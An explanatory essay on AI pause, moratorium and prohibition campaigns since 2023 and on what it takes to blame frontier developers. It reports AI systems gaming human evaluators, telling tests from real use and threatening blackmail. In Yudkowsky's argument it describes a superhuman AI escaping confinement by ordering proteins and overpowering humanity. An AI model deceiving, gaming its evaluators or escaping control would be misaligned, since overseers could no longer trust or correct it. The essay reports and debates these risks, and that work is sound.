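# Pause and moratorium campaigns that hold AI developers to blame

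## Pauses, moratoriums and what it takes to blame a developer

Since 2023, several public campaigns have called for a halt to the training of more powerful artificial intelligence. Their organisers have written open letters, gone on hunger strike, blocked office doors and staged a mock trial. They disagree about many things, including how long the halt should last, but they make much the same charge against frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The campaigners argue that these companies are building systems nobody can reliably control, that their leaders know it, and that the companies must therefore stop. Whether the charge is fair depends partly on how such systems are made and partly on what it takes to blame anyone for a danger.

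### How developers train a model, and why they cannot fully predict it

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Nobody sets these strengths, called weights, by hand. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that the next output is slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model useful. People or automatic checks score its answers, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad.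 Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies can attempt it, and those are the companies a campaign would have to ask to stop.

Developers choose the data, the size of the network and the scoring rule, but not what the network learns from them. An engineer cannot prevent deception by writing "never deceive a user" in a line of code. Developers can test the finished model, but tests cover only a sample of the situations it will meet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

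Misalignment is one kind of failure, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Sometimes the cause is a scoring rule that rewards a stand-in for what people want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them right more often. In other cases the rule is sound but the model learns the wrong thing from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Released products have also behaved in ways their makers did not intend. An early version of a leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you".

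Researchers disagree about how much follows from such examples. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that, on a broad definition of misalignment, it would be no surprise if artificial agents turned out misaligned to some degree. Catastrophe requires something much more specific, such as an agent that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of human beings. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that there may be no general guarantee that a complex system will meet even a fixed target in a fixed environment, and that rare failures add up at large scale. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the term "misalignment" on the grounds that language models have no goals that could diverge from ours. It argues that what people call misalignment is a mismatch between a training procedure and the behaviour its designers specified, which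 makes it a product fault that people have to find and fix.

### Three kinds of halt

Campaigners have asked for pauses, moratoriums and prohibitions, and the words are not interchangeable.

| | Who must act | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Developers, who stop training more capable models | A fixed time, or until stated conditions hold | The date arrives or the conditions hold |
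| Moratorium | Governments, whether or not companies agree | As long as governments keep it in force | Governments lift it or let it lapse |
| Prohibition | Governments, which ban the building of a kind of system | Indefinitely | Only the fulfilment of stated conditions |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first in the series, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute, a nonprofit, said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI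 that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in".

Training resumes when a six-month pause runs out unless someone makes the case for an extension, whereas under the prohibition, work stays stopped until someone shows that the conditions hold. The two also differ in who can be blamed for refusing. A developer can refuse a pause, but only a government can refuse to enact a moratorium, although a company may well lobby against one.

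Common usage is looser than the table, so it is safer to judge a demand by its terms than by its label. Fortune (2023) called the six-month pause a "moratorium", and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, used the same word in a newsletter headline about the 2025 call for a prohibition.

### What blame requires

The word "responsible" causes a lot of trouble in this debate because it can mean that someone has a duty, caused an outcome or deserves blame. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5 per cent if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage, and the category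 included misuse and accident as well as misalignment. Asked who should deal with AI risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is responsibility in the sense of duty, so the ranking is not a finding that anyone has done wrong.

Causing something is also different from deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If she had no reason to expect anything of the kind, it is doubtful that she deserves blame. A person is normally culpable for an act or a risk, meaning that they deserve blame for it, only if the act or risk is theirs, they knew or should have known about the danger, they could have done otherwise, and they had no adequate justification.

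*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) includes an argument that humans remain at least partly responsible for harm done by autonomous agents. On this argument, the difficulty of attributing a machine's acts to people is mostly an illusion, because the agents act within collaborations between humans and AI, and developers help decide how much supervision those collaborations involve. The paper's example is Google, which accepted "some responsibility" when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus.

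The knowledge condition is harder, and philosophers are deeply divided over it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. She is to blame if her ignorance is her own fault. Some philosophers hold that all such blame must trace back to a moment when the person did something they consciously believed was wrong. Such moments are rare or hard to identify, and these philosophers accept that we would have to give up most everyday blame. Their opponents think it is enough that the person held the belief without consciously thinking about it, or even that they could have realised the act was wrong. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies a "should have known" standard to AI companies.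 Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape blame by declining to think about where it will land. By the same reasoning, civilian developers bear some initial responsibility for military uses of their systems that they never wanted but could reasonably foresee, unless they take steps to make those uses less likely.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the requirement that a person could have done otherwise to be responsible for an act. In his example, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something. Unknown to him, Black is ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems responsible. Critics have replied that the example either assumes what it sets out to prove or leaves Jones an alternative after all. Frankfurt concluded that when people act for their own reasons, it hardly matters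 whether something else would have made them act the same way.

Lastly, a person may have a justification or an excuse. Someone who offers a justification claims that the act was right in the circumstances, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but asks for less blame. *What Is an Excuse?* (2018) explains the difference in terms of fairness, arguing that excusing conditions limit how far blame is a fair response to wrongdoing. The most common reply to the campaigns is the race defence, which holds that a company cannot stop alone because rivals would carry on and perhaps do worse. People use it both to deny that a developer has a real alternative and to claim that carrying on is the better choice, and these two claims need separate answers.

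### Negligence, recklessness and the law

A driver with failing brakes is reckless if she has felt the pedal sink towards the floor all week and drives the children to school anyway. She knows of a serious risk to others and disregards it without good reason. She would be negligent instead if she were unaware of the risk but ought to have known about it, for example because she had not had the car checked for years and had paid no attention to a grinding noise that any careful driver would have heard.

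The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, draws the same line. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but is not. In both cases the lapse must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or careful person would behave. Causing a result "knowingly" is more serious and requires awareness that the result is practically certain. When campaigners say that developers know what they are doing, they mostly mean that developers know of a risk, so the fitting legal term is recklessness. The definitions can also apply to companies, since the Code counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant.

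Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is "unjustifiable". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law modelled on the Code, quotes the Code's drafters on a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless if he or she reasonably believes that the patient has no safer chance. The drafters admitted that they could find no formula for the final judgement that did not beg the question. A jury has to consider the size of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew, and then decide whether to condemn the conduct.

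Moral blame and legal liability often do not match. Strict liability requires no proof of a guilty mind, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a case for strict liability offences against developers whose AI agents create risks to society as a whole, by analogy with chemical manufacturing. A company could then be convicted without having been careless. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* warns of the reverse, where a developer uses strategies that would shield it from liability but still be morally risky. Negligence can also have two legal standards. Open Casebook notes that many American jurisdictions require a worse lapse for criminal negligence than for negligence in a civil claim for damages.

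The campaigns are chiefly about harm that people predict but that has not yet happened. A civil claim for damages ordinarily requires an injury, but moral blame does not. The driver with the bad brakes is reckless on the way to school whether or not she hits anyone.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Later campaigns repeatedly cite one sentence as evidence that developers knew of the risk. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists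 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Anthropic's president and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

The sentence was short by design. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), that the organisers had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who until then had voiced such worries only in private. Keeping it short allowed people who disagreed about remedies to sign, but it also limits what their signatures can prove. The text contains no probability, date or promise to act, and the press release placed the danger in "advanced, future AI systems", not in the products of 2023. The signatories publicly accepted that AI carries a risk of human extinction and that reducing it should rank among the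 world's priorities.

That has been enough for many accusers. An opinion piece in Capital Brief, *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, stresses that the executives signed voluntarily: "Nobody held a gun to their heads." The pause letter, published two months before the statement, had already used company heads' words against their companies, citing press interviews with Altman and Hassabis to show that leading laboratories acknowledged the risks.

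Other critics drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same signatures. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, including data theft, heavy energy use and the spread of bias. Vice reported similar complaints from AI researchers and ethicists. Critics like Bender hold that talk of misaligned machines hides companies' decisions, while the campaigners use the same talk to blame companies for them.

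The two sides can agree more than they seem to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the word "misaligned" to AI companies themselves, whose goals may conflict with those of the communities they affect. Goudarzi (2023) quoted Bender approvingly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and called the fear of malign machines "science fictionish", but also observed that people decide whether to build AI, unlike a tsunami. Goudarzi wrote that if AI's makers were really so worried, perhaps it was time to brake.

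## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

The series of campaigns began with a letter of barely two pages, which the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to the institute's FAQ, its staff wrote the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune covered the launch on 29 March, and by 5 May the institute counted 27,565.

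Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew most of the headlines, but people from the AI industry also signed. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which had helped create a popular image generator, and Connor Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture. The prominent signatories also included three DeepMind researchers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and neither did the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the letter's demands were too modest. Pranksters added a few fake names after someone leaked the letter early.

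### A ceiling at GPT-4

The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but the letter contains no measure of power. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what the phrase covered. The institute wrote in its FAQ that most researchers treat the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not suggest a figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could say exactly which training runs would use more.

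Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the era of "giant models" was ending and that developers would improve models in other ways (Meyer, 2023). In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two critics of exaggerated claims about AI, similarly argued that progress now came mainly from connecting models to other software. They added that a compressed model could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. If so, a company could respect a ceiling on training and still release something riskier than before. The ceiling worked better as a way of deciding whom to ask to pause, because only a few companies could exceed it and everyone else could carry on.

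The pause also had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", so OpenAI, for example, could not object that it was being asked to stop while Google carried on. But each company could truthfully say that the others had not agreed, so the demand could fail without any company refusing it. The institute proposed a government moratorium as a fallback, but set no deadline, named no government and gave nobody the task of declaring that the companies had failed to pause.

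During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials, where the prosecution has to prove guilt to that standard, but the letter applies it to developers, who would have to prove safety. In a footnote, the letter claims "ample legal precedent" and cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

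Reasonable doubt concerns how sure the evidence leaves us, while unreasonable risk concerns how much danger we will accept. A developer might prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a system carries a small risk, which may be a reasonable one. With its footnote, the letter therefore sets a hard test that a developer could in principle pass, but without the footnote it comes close to requiring proof that nothing will go wrong. Researchers understand the inner workings of these models too poorly to provide that proof for any of them.

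It is also unclear what should happen if six months pass and no protocols exist. The letter calls for a pause of "at least" six months, but it also says that powerful systems should be developed only once "we are confident" that their effects will be good and their risks manageable, which would keep training stopped until that confidence existed. The institute conceded in the FAQ that governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The text supports both readings, so a person could sign it believing they were asking for a short pause or for a halt with no end date.

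To show that such a halt was possible, the institute listed technologies that society had already restrained, including human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes. Its FAQ also cites the Asilomar conference of 1975. Concerned about possible hazards, biologists had halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to conduct the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan thought such comparisons misleading, because language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons or clones, the price was falling fast and the know-how had already spread. The biologists at Asilomar were also mostly academics, with no rival products on the market.

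### Accusation and excuse in the same text

The letter's most serious accusation is that developers are racing to build minds that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that the careful planning such systems require "is not happening". Since the letter also cites company heads acknowledging the risks, this is close to a charge of recklessness.

The letter also objects to AI developers' authority to make certain decisions. After asking whether we should automate away fulfilling jobs, or build minds that might one day replace us, it continues: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." A company could be scrupulously careful and still have no right to settle such questions for everyone else, so better safety work would not answer this objection.

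The institute then used OpenAI's own words against it. In a statement about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task, OpenAI had written that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems. It added that the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The institute answered in the letter, "We agree. That point is now." The quotation is good evidence that OpenAI had considered outside review and limits on growth. It is weaker evidence that the company was breaking its word, because OpenAI had hedged with "at some point" and "may" and had spoken of slower growth, not a stop. The quotation also doesn't show whether the time had come, which was the point in dispute.

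One phrase in the letter, however, softens the blame on the companies. It describes them as "locked in an out-of-control race", which suggests that they are not entirely free to leave. The institute went further in the FAQ, saying it believed that the developers "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to continue. It argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

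Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, made the point more strongly six months later. He told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped" in a destructive contest with one another, and that "no company can pause alone". Tegmark was therefore making the race defence on behalf of the people his own campaign wanted to stop.

Tegmark's evidence came from private conversations with executives he did not name, and an executive gives up nothing by telling a campaigner that he would stop if he could. If the executives meant it, competitive pressure might excuse a company for not stopping while its rivals continued, but it does not explain why no leading developer answered the letter by announcing that it would stop if the others did. A company would have given up little by making that offer, which was close to what the letter requested.

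Some signatories blamed both the race and the companies taking part in it. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, described the race as "a vicious circle" in May 2023 and called the companies' competitive strategy "unhealthy", according to Fortune (2023).

### What the signatories believed

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) examines why people signed the open letter. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory from their own university, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, some by filling in a form, and the students spoke with 21. The contributors ranged from retired academics to chief executives.

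Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect" one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the names at the top gave the letter a chance of having an impact. One signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about.

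Some signatories wanted regulators to act, and others wanted the public to pay attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. A few signatories hoped to make it easier for developers to slow down. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".

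Many signatories did not demonise the people building the models. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT and was once a visiting researcher at OpenAI, said that everything was happening "because of competition", meaning market forces and the desire for power as well as money. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said the companies were "not actively interested in destroying the world" but did not trust one another to stop. Struckman and Kupiec call this pressure Moloch, after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Tegmark had used the same name in an interview a month after the letter.

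Other contributors were much less forgiving. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, called the industry's way of releasing AI "pretty reckless at this point", because companies saw their prototypes doing ridiculous things and then doubled down. The conduct he described is close to recklessness in the legal sense, since the companies saw a warning and carried on, but he was talking about releasing products and the letter was about training them. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the practice "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, a founder of the modern field of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build it and let the public try it out.

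Perilli doubted that competition forced developers to continue. Building the first artificial general intelligence was the chance of a lifetime, he said, and he asked whether people who realised that would let "a group of researchers or AI ethicists get in the way". If he was right about their motives, the race defence is much weaker. Like Jones in Frankfurt's example, a developer that continues because it wants to be first is acting for its own reasons, even if its rivals would have forced it to continue anyway.

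Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and had strong selection bias. Most of the interviews took place a month or more after the letter appeared, when it was plain that no pause was coming, and people may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been. Even so, the answers make it hard to treat all 27,565 signatures as endorsements of the letter's case against the developers. The contributors shared a belief that AI was moving too fast and that someone should say so.

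### The objections of 2023

Within days, some of the researchers whose work the letter cited disowned it. The letter opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and cites twelve works in a footnote. One is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and a fourth researcher. According to Gebru, quoted in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, one of the paper's main points was that claiming such models have "human-competitive intelligence" is itself among their biggest harms. In response, Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter.

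That was a poor answer to Gebru, because she had rejected that very sentence. It is a better answer to Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut. She had argued, in the paper the letter cites, that AI already in use could affect climate change, nuclear war and other threats to human survival. She agreed that the risks were serious but objected to the idea that AI must reach human-level intelligence before it can make them worse. The letter also cites Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who stood by it.

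A wider complaint was that the letter overlooked people whom AI was already hurting. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said that hypothetical and long-term risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Kapoor and Narayanan worked through the letter's questions and matched each imagined danger with one that already existed:

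- The letter warns of machines flooding the world with propaganda. They were more worried about people trusting careless output, and gave the example of the news site CNET, which had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41.
- The letter asks whether we should automate away all jobs. They pointed to artists whose work companies had used without credit or payment, and to workers who had filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
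- The letter raises the loss of control over civilisation. They pointed to chatbots that leaked confidential details, and to the prospect of hackers taking over AI assistants.

In its FAQ, the institute replied that the two sets of concerns were "not mutually exclusive" and listed its support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms. That fairly described what the institute cared about, but halting the training of new models would have done nothing about the models already on sale, which the institute had expressly excluded from the pause. The letter also proposed measures that might have helped, such as new regulators, auditing and liability for harm that AI causes, but hardly anyone remembers it for those.

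Signatories and critics agreed more than their dispute suggested. Several of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried most about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. One signatory, Winfield, was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators, as were many of the letter's critics.

Bender called the letter "just dripping with AI hype" and denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was trying to. Kapoor and Narayanan called it an example of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of a product and so flatters the companies that sell it. They added that fear of misuse gave developers an excuse for secrecy. These objections are part of a broader complaint that talk of runaway machines hides the decisions of companies. The institute replied that it knew of no law of nature that ruled out artificial general intelligence. It assumed that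 the technology might arrive sooner than many expected, but accepted that it might be wrong. It pointed readers who disagreed to what had already happened, such as the 2022 demonstration that a model for designing medicines could also design biochemical weapons.

The hype objection combined a forecast with a political argument. The forecast has held up poorly, because models after GPT-4 became far more capable, as the institute had expected. The political argument does not depend on the forecast, since impressive capabilities can still help a company justify secrecy or win favourable treatment.

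Musk's signature made it easy to question the motives behind the letter. He had co-founded OpenAI and later left it. In March 2023, the month of the letter, he registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada, and launched it publicly that July. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to the institute. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a ceiling at GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI while other companies, many of which employed signatories, caught up. Dori-Hacohen found it "pretty rich" that Musk signed a warning about propaganda after reports of rising misinformation on Twitter, which he owned.

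Tegmark called the suspicion "hilarious" and said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. "This is not about one company," he said. His reply addressed who wrote the letter, but Spinellis's point was about whom it would help, and a cap at the level of the leading product does favour developers who are behind. The institute's best reply was its answer to the FAQ question about foreign competitors, which said that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'".

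This reply complicates the institute's own account of the race. If six months is too short for a rival to catch up, a leading company could have paused that long with little risk to its lead, which makes it harder to see how the company was trapped. The two claims are consistent only if the pressure came from competitors close behind and not from abroad. That may well have been true in 2023, but the FAQ does not make the distinction.

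Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, complained that the letter contained no proposals, and that people who had worked on the problem for a decade were merely suggesting that everyone get together and work on it. He was wrong about the proposals, since the letter listed measures for governments. But he was right that something was missing, because the institute wanted six months of work on safety protocols without saying what a protocol might contain.

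### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter. Altman responded on 13 April, speaking by video link at an MIT event. According to Business Insider, he agreed with "parts of the thrust" but said that the letter "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying the safety of GPT-4 between the end of its training and its release. He also said that an early version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. The company was not, and would not "for some time", he said, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). He added that the letter had "totally left out" the safety issues raised by what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

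In these remarks Altman argued that OpenAI was already being careful and that the letter had aimed at the wrong target, but he did not say that he was trapped. The first argument does not answer the letter's demand, because testing a model after training it is no reason to train a stronger one. If OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for some time, it was already doing roughly what the letter asked, at least for the moment, and would have given up little by promising to continue for six months. Altman made no such promise, and his informal remark about the company's plans was neither verifiable nor binding.

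Six weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, which did not call for a halt to anything. Fortune (2023) observed that many leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed this statement, which was 22 words long and had even less room for technical nuance.

### Why no pause followed

No developer announced a pause, no government imposed a moratorium, and the companies went on to train more powerful models. Comparing the campaign with other disputes can help explain this outcome. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI. They found 87 candidates in a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and news reports, and kept those in which an identifiable group had taken concrete action against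 an identifiable target. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They resolved disagreements over 12 cases by finding more evidence and discussing it.

The study treats each dispute as an attempt to hold someone to account. It uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's theory, in which holding people to account means making them explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Institutions mostly resisted, and Pi and colleagues sort their resistance into six kinds.

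| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Denying or playing down harm | The robotaxi company Cruise at first left out of its report that a car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting ways to challenge | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
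| Justifying the system | Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Avoiding scrutiny | The state of Idaho claimed that its formula for disability benefits was a trade secret |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Amazon appealed against a fine for monitoring workers and kept up the practice meanwhile |

The response to the pause letter is not among the six. Pi and colleagues classify it as "symbolic or no response", a label they give to only one other response, Anthropic's to a 2025 hunger strike. Altman's remarks at MIT arguably amounted to slightly more than that, since he defended his company's conduct. But most of the institutions in the table had to respond because they faced a court, a regulator or customers with a grievance, while the developers did not have to answer the letter. In Bovens's terms, its signatories could question and judge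 the companies but could not impose consequences.

Pi and colleagues compare the letter with two other campaigns that failed despite plenty of supporters and publicity. Consumer groups in São Paulo had opposed facial recognition on the metro, and Google and Amazon employees had protested against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In all three cases, they find, the anticipated harm had not yet fully happened, which left room to dispute who was to blame and made the harm seem less urgent. All three demands also threatened something the institution regarded as essential, which for AI developers was the commercial direction of the whole industry.

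Disputes that ended quickly were very different from the one over the pause letter. In August 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, and within days the government went back to teachers' grades. The students could show the damage, everyone knew who had caused it, and an alternative was already available.

The threat to core interests seems to be the bigger of the two obstacles, as the study's own cases suggest. Campaigners have succeeded against harms that had not yet happened. In 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations persuaded San Francisco to ban the city's own use of facial recognition before it became widespread. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. But San Francisco was giving up a tool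 and Google a single contract, whereas the pause letter's signatories asked companies to stop making the product on which they were staking their future.

This compares a few cases from a collection that Pi and colleagues chose for its variety, so it cannot show how often campaigns fail because the harm is only anticipated. They advise campaigners in this position to collect evidence and win procedural safeguards before demanding that a system be withdrawn.

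Tegmark told The Guardian in September 2023 that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, but that its impact had exceeded his hopes. He cited hearings in the US Senate and the British government's plan for a global summit on AI safety that November, and said people could now voice alarm about AI without being taken for Luddites. These results were roughly what the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study had wanted. Tegmark still thought a halt was necessary, but instead of setting a number of months, he said work on more powerful models should stop "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards".

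## The call to shut down all frontier training

On 29 March 2023, as the pause letter was making its first headlines, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a response in TIME calling on governments to stop all large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely. Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He respected the people who had signed the letter and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little". He and his colleagues have since expanded his demand into a book and a draft treaty.

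### Why the first failure would be the last

The pause letter warned of AI that could compete with humans. Yudkowsky thought the real danger would come with AI smarter than humans. He also thought a laboratory might build such a system without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance where the critical threshold lies.

He argued that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people. An AI without that care could kill people without hating them, since it could have other uses for the atoms they are made of. Humans would lose the conflict as surely as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish 15, a very strong chess program. Confining the AI to a computer would not help for long, because it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and so start building things in the physical world.

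Yudkowsky concluded that building superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He accepted that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but thought this would take new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI from today's neural networks.

Engineers usually overcome this sort of ignorance by trial and error. Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and engineers improved them partly by learning from those failures, according to *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's later book. But nobody would be left to learn from an AI that had killed everyone. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but a method that controls an AI too weak to escape may fail on one strong enough to do so. On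 this argument, the method would not be properly tested until it was used on an AI able to overpower humanity.

That is why a six-month pause seemed pointless to him. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. The estimate is rough, because the time it takes to build a technology is a poor guide to the time it takes to control it. The companies' plans did not reassure him either. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

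### What the airstrike passage says

Yudkowsky asked governments to close every large cluster of GPUs, the specialised chips that developers use for training, and to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. The cap would fall as training methods became more efficient. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. He was tempted to exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology, but would drop the idea if it complicated matters at all. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

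The most contentious passage concerns countries outside the agreement. If intelligence showed that one was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that preventing extinction should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

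Under Yudkowsky's proposal, states would do the bombing, and only after an agreement existed. He did not call for attacks by private citizens or for nuclear strikes. In an addendum two days later, he explained that he meant the risk of retaliation by a nuclear power whose data centre the allies had destroyed, which is the natural reading of the article. But the addendum also describes the target as a data centre "that might kill everyone on Earth", whereas the article mentions only a GPU cluster in a country outside the agreement. On the article's wording, a state that had never accepted the ban could lose a data centre before anyone had shown what it was for.

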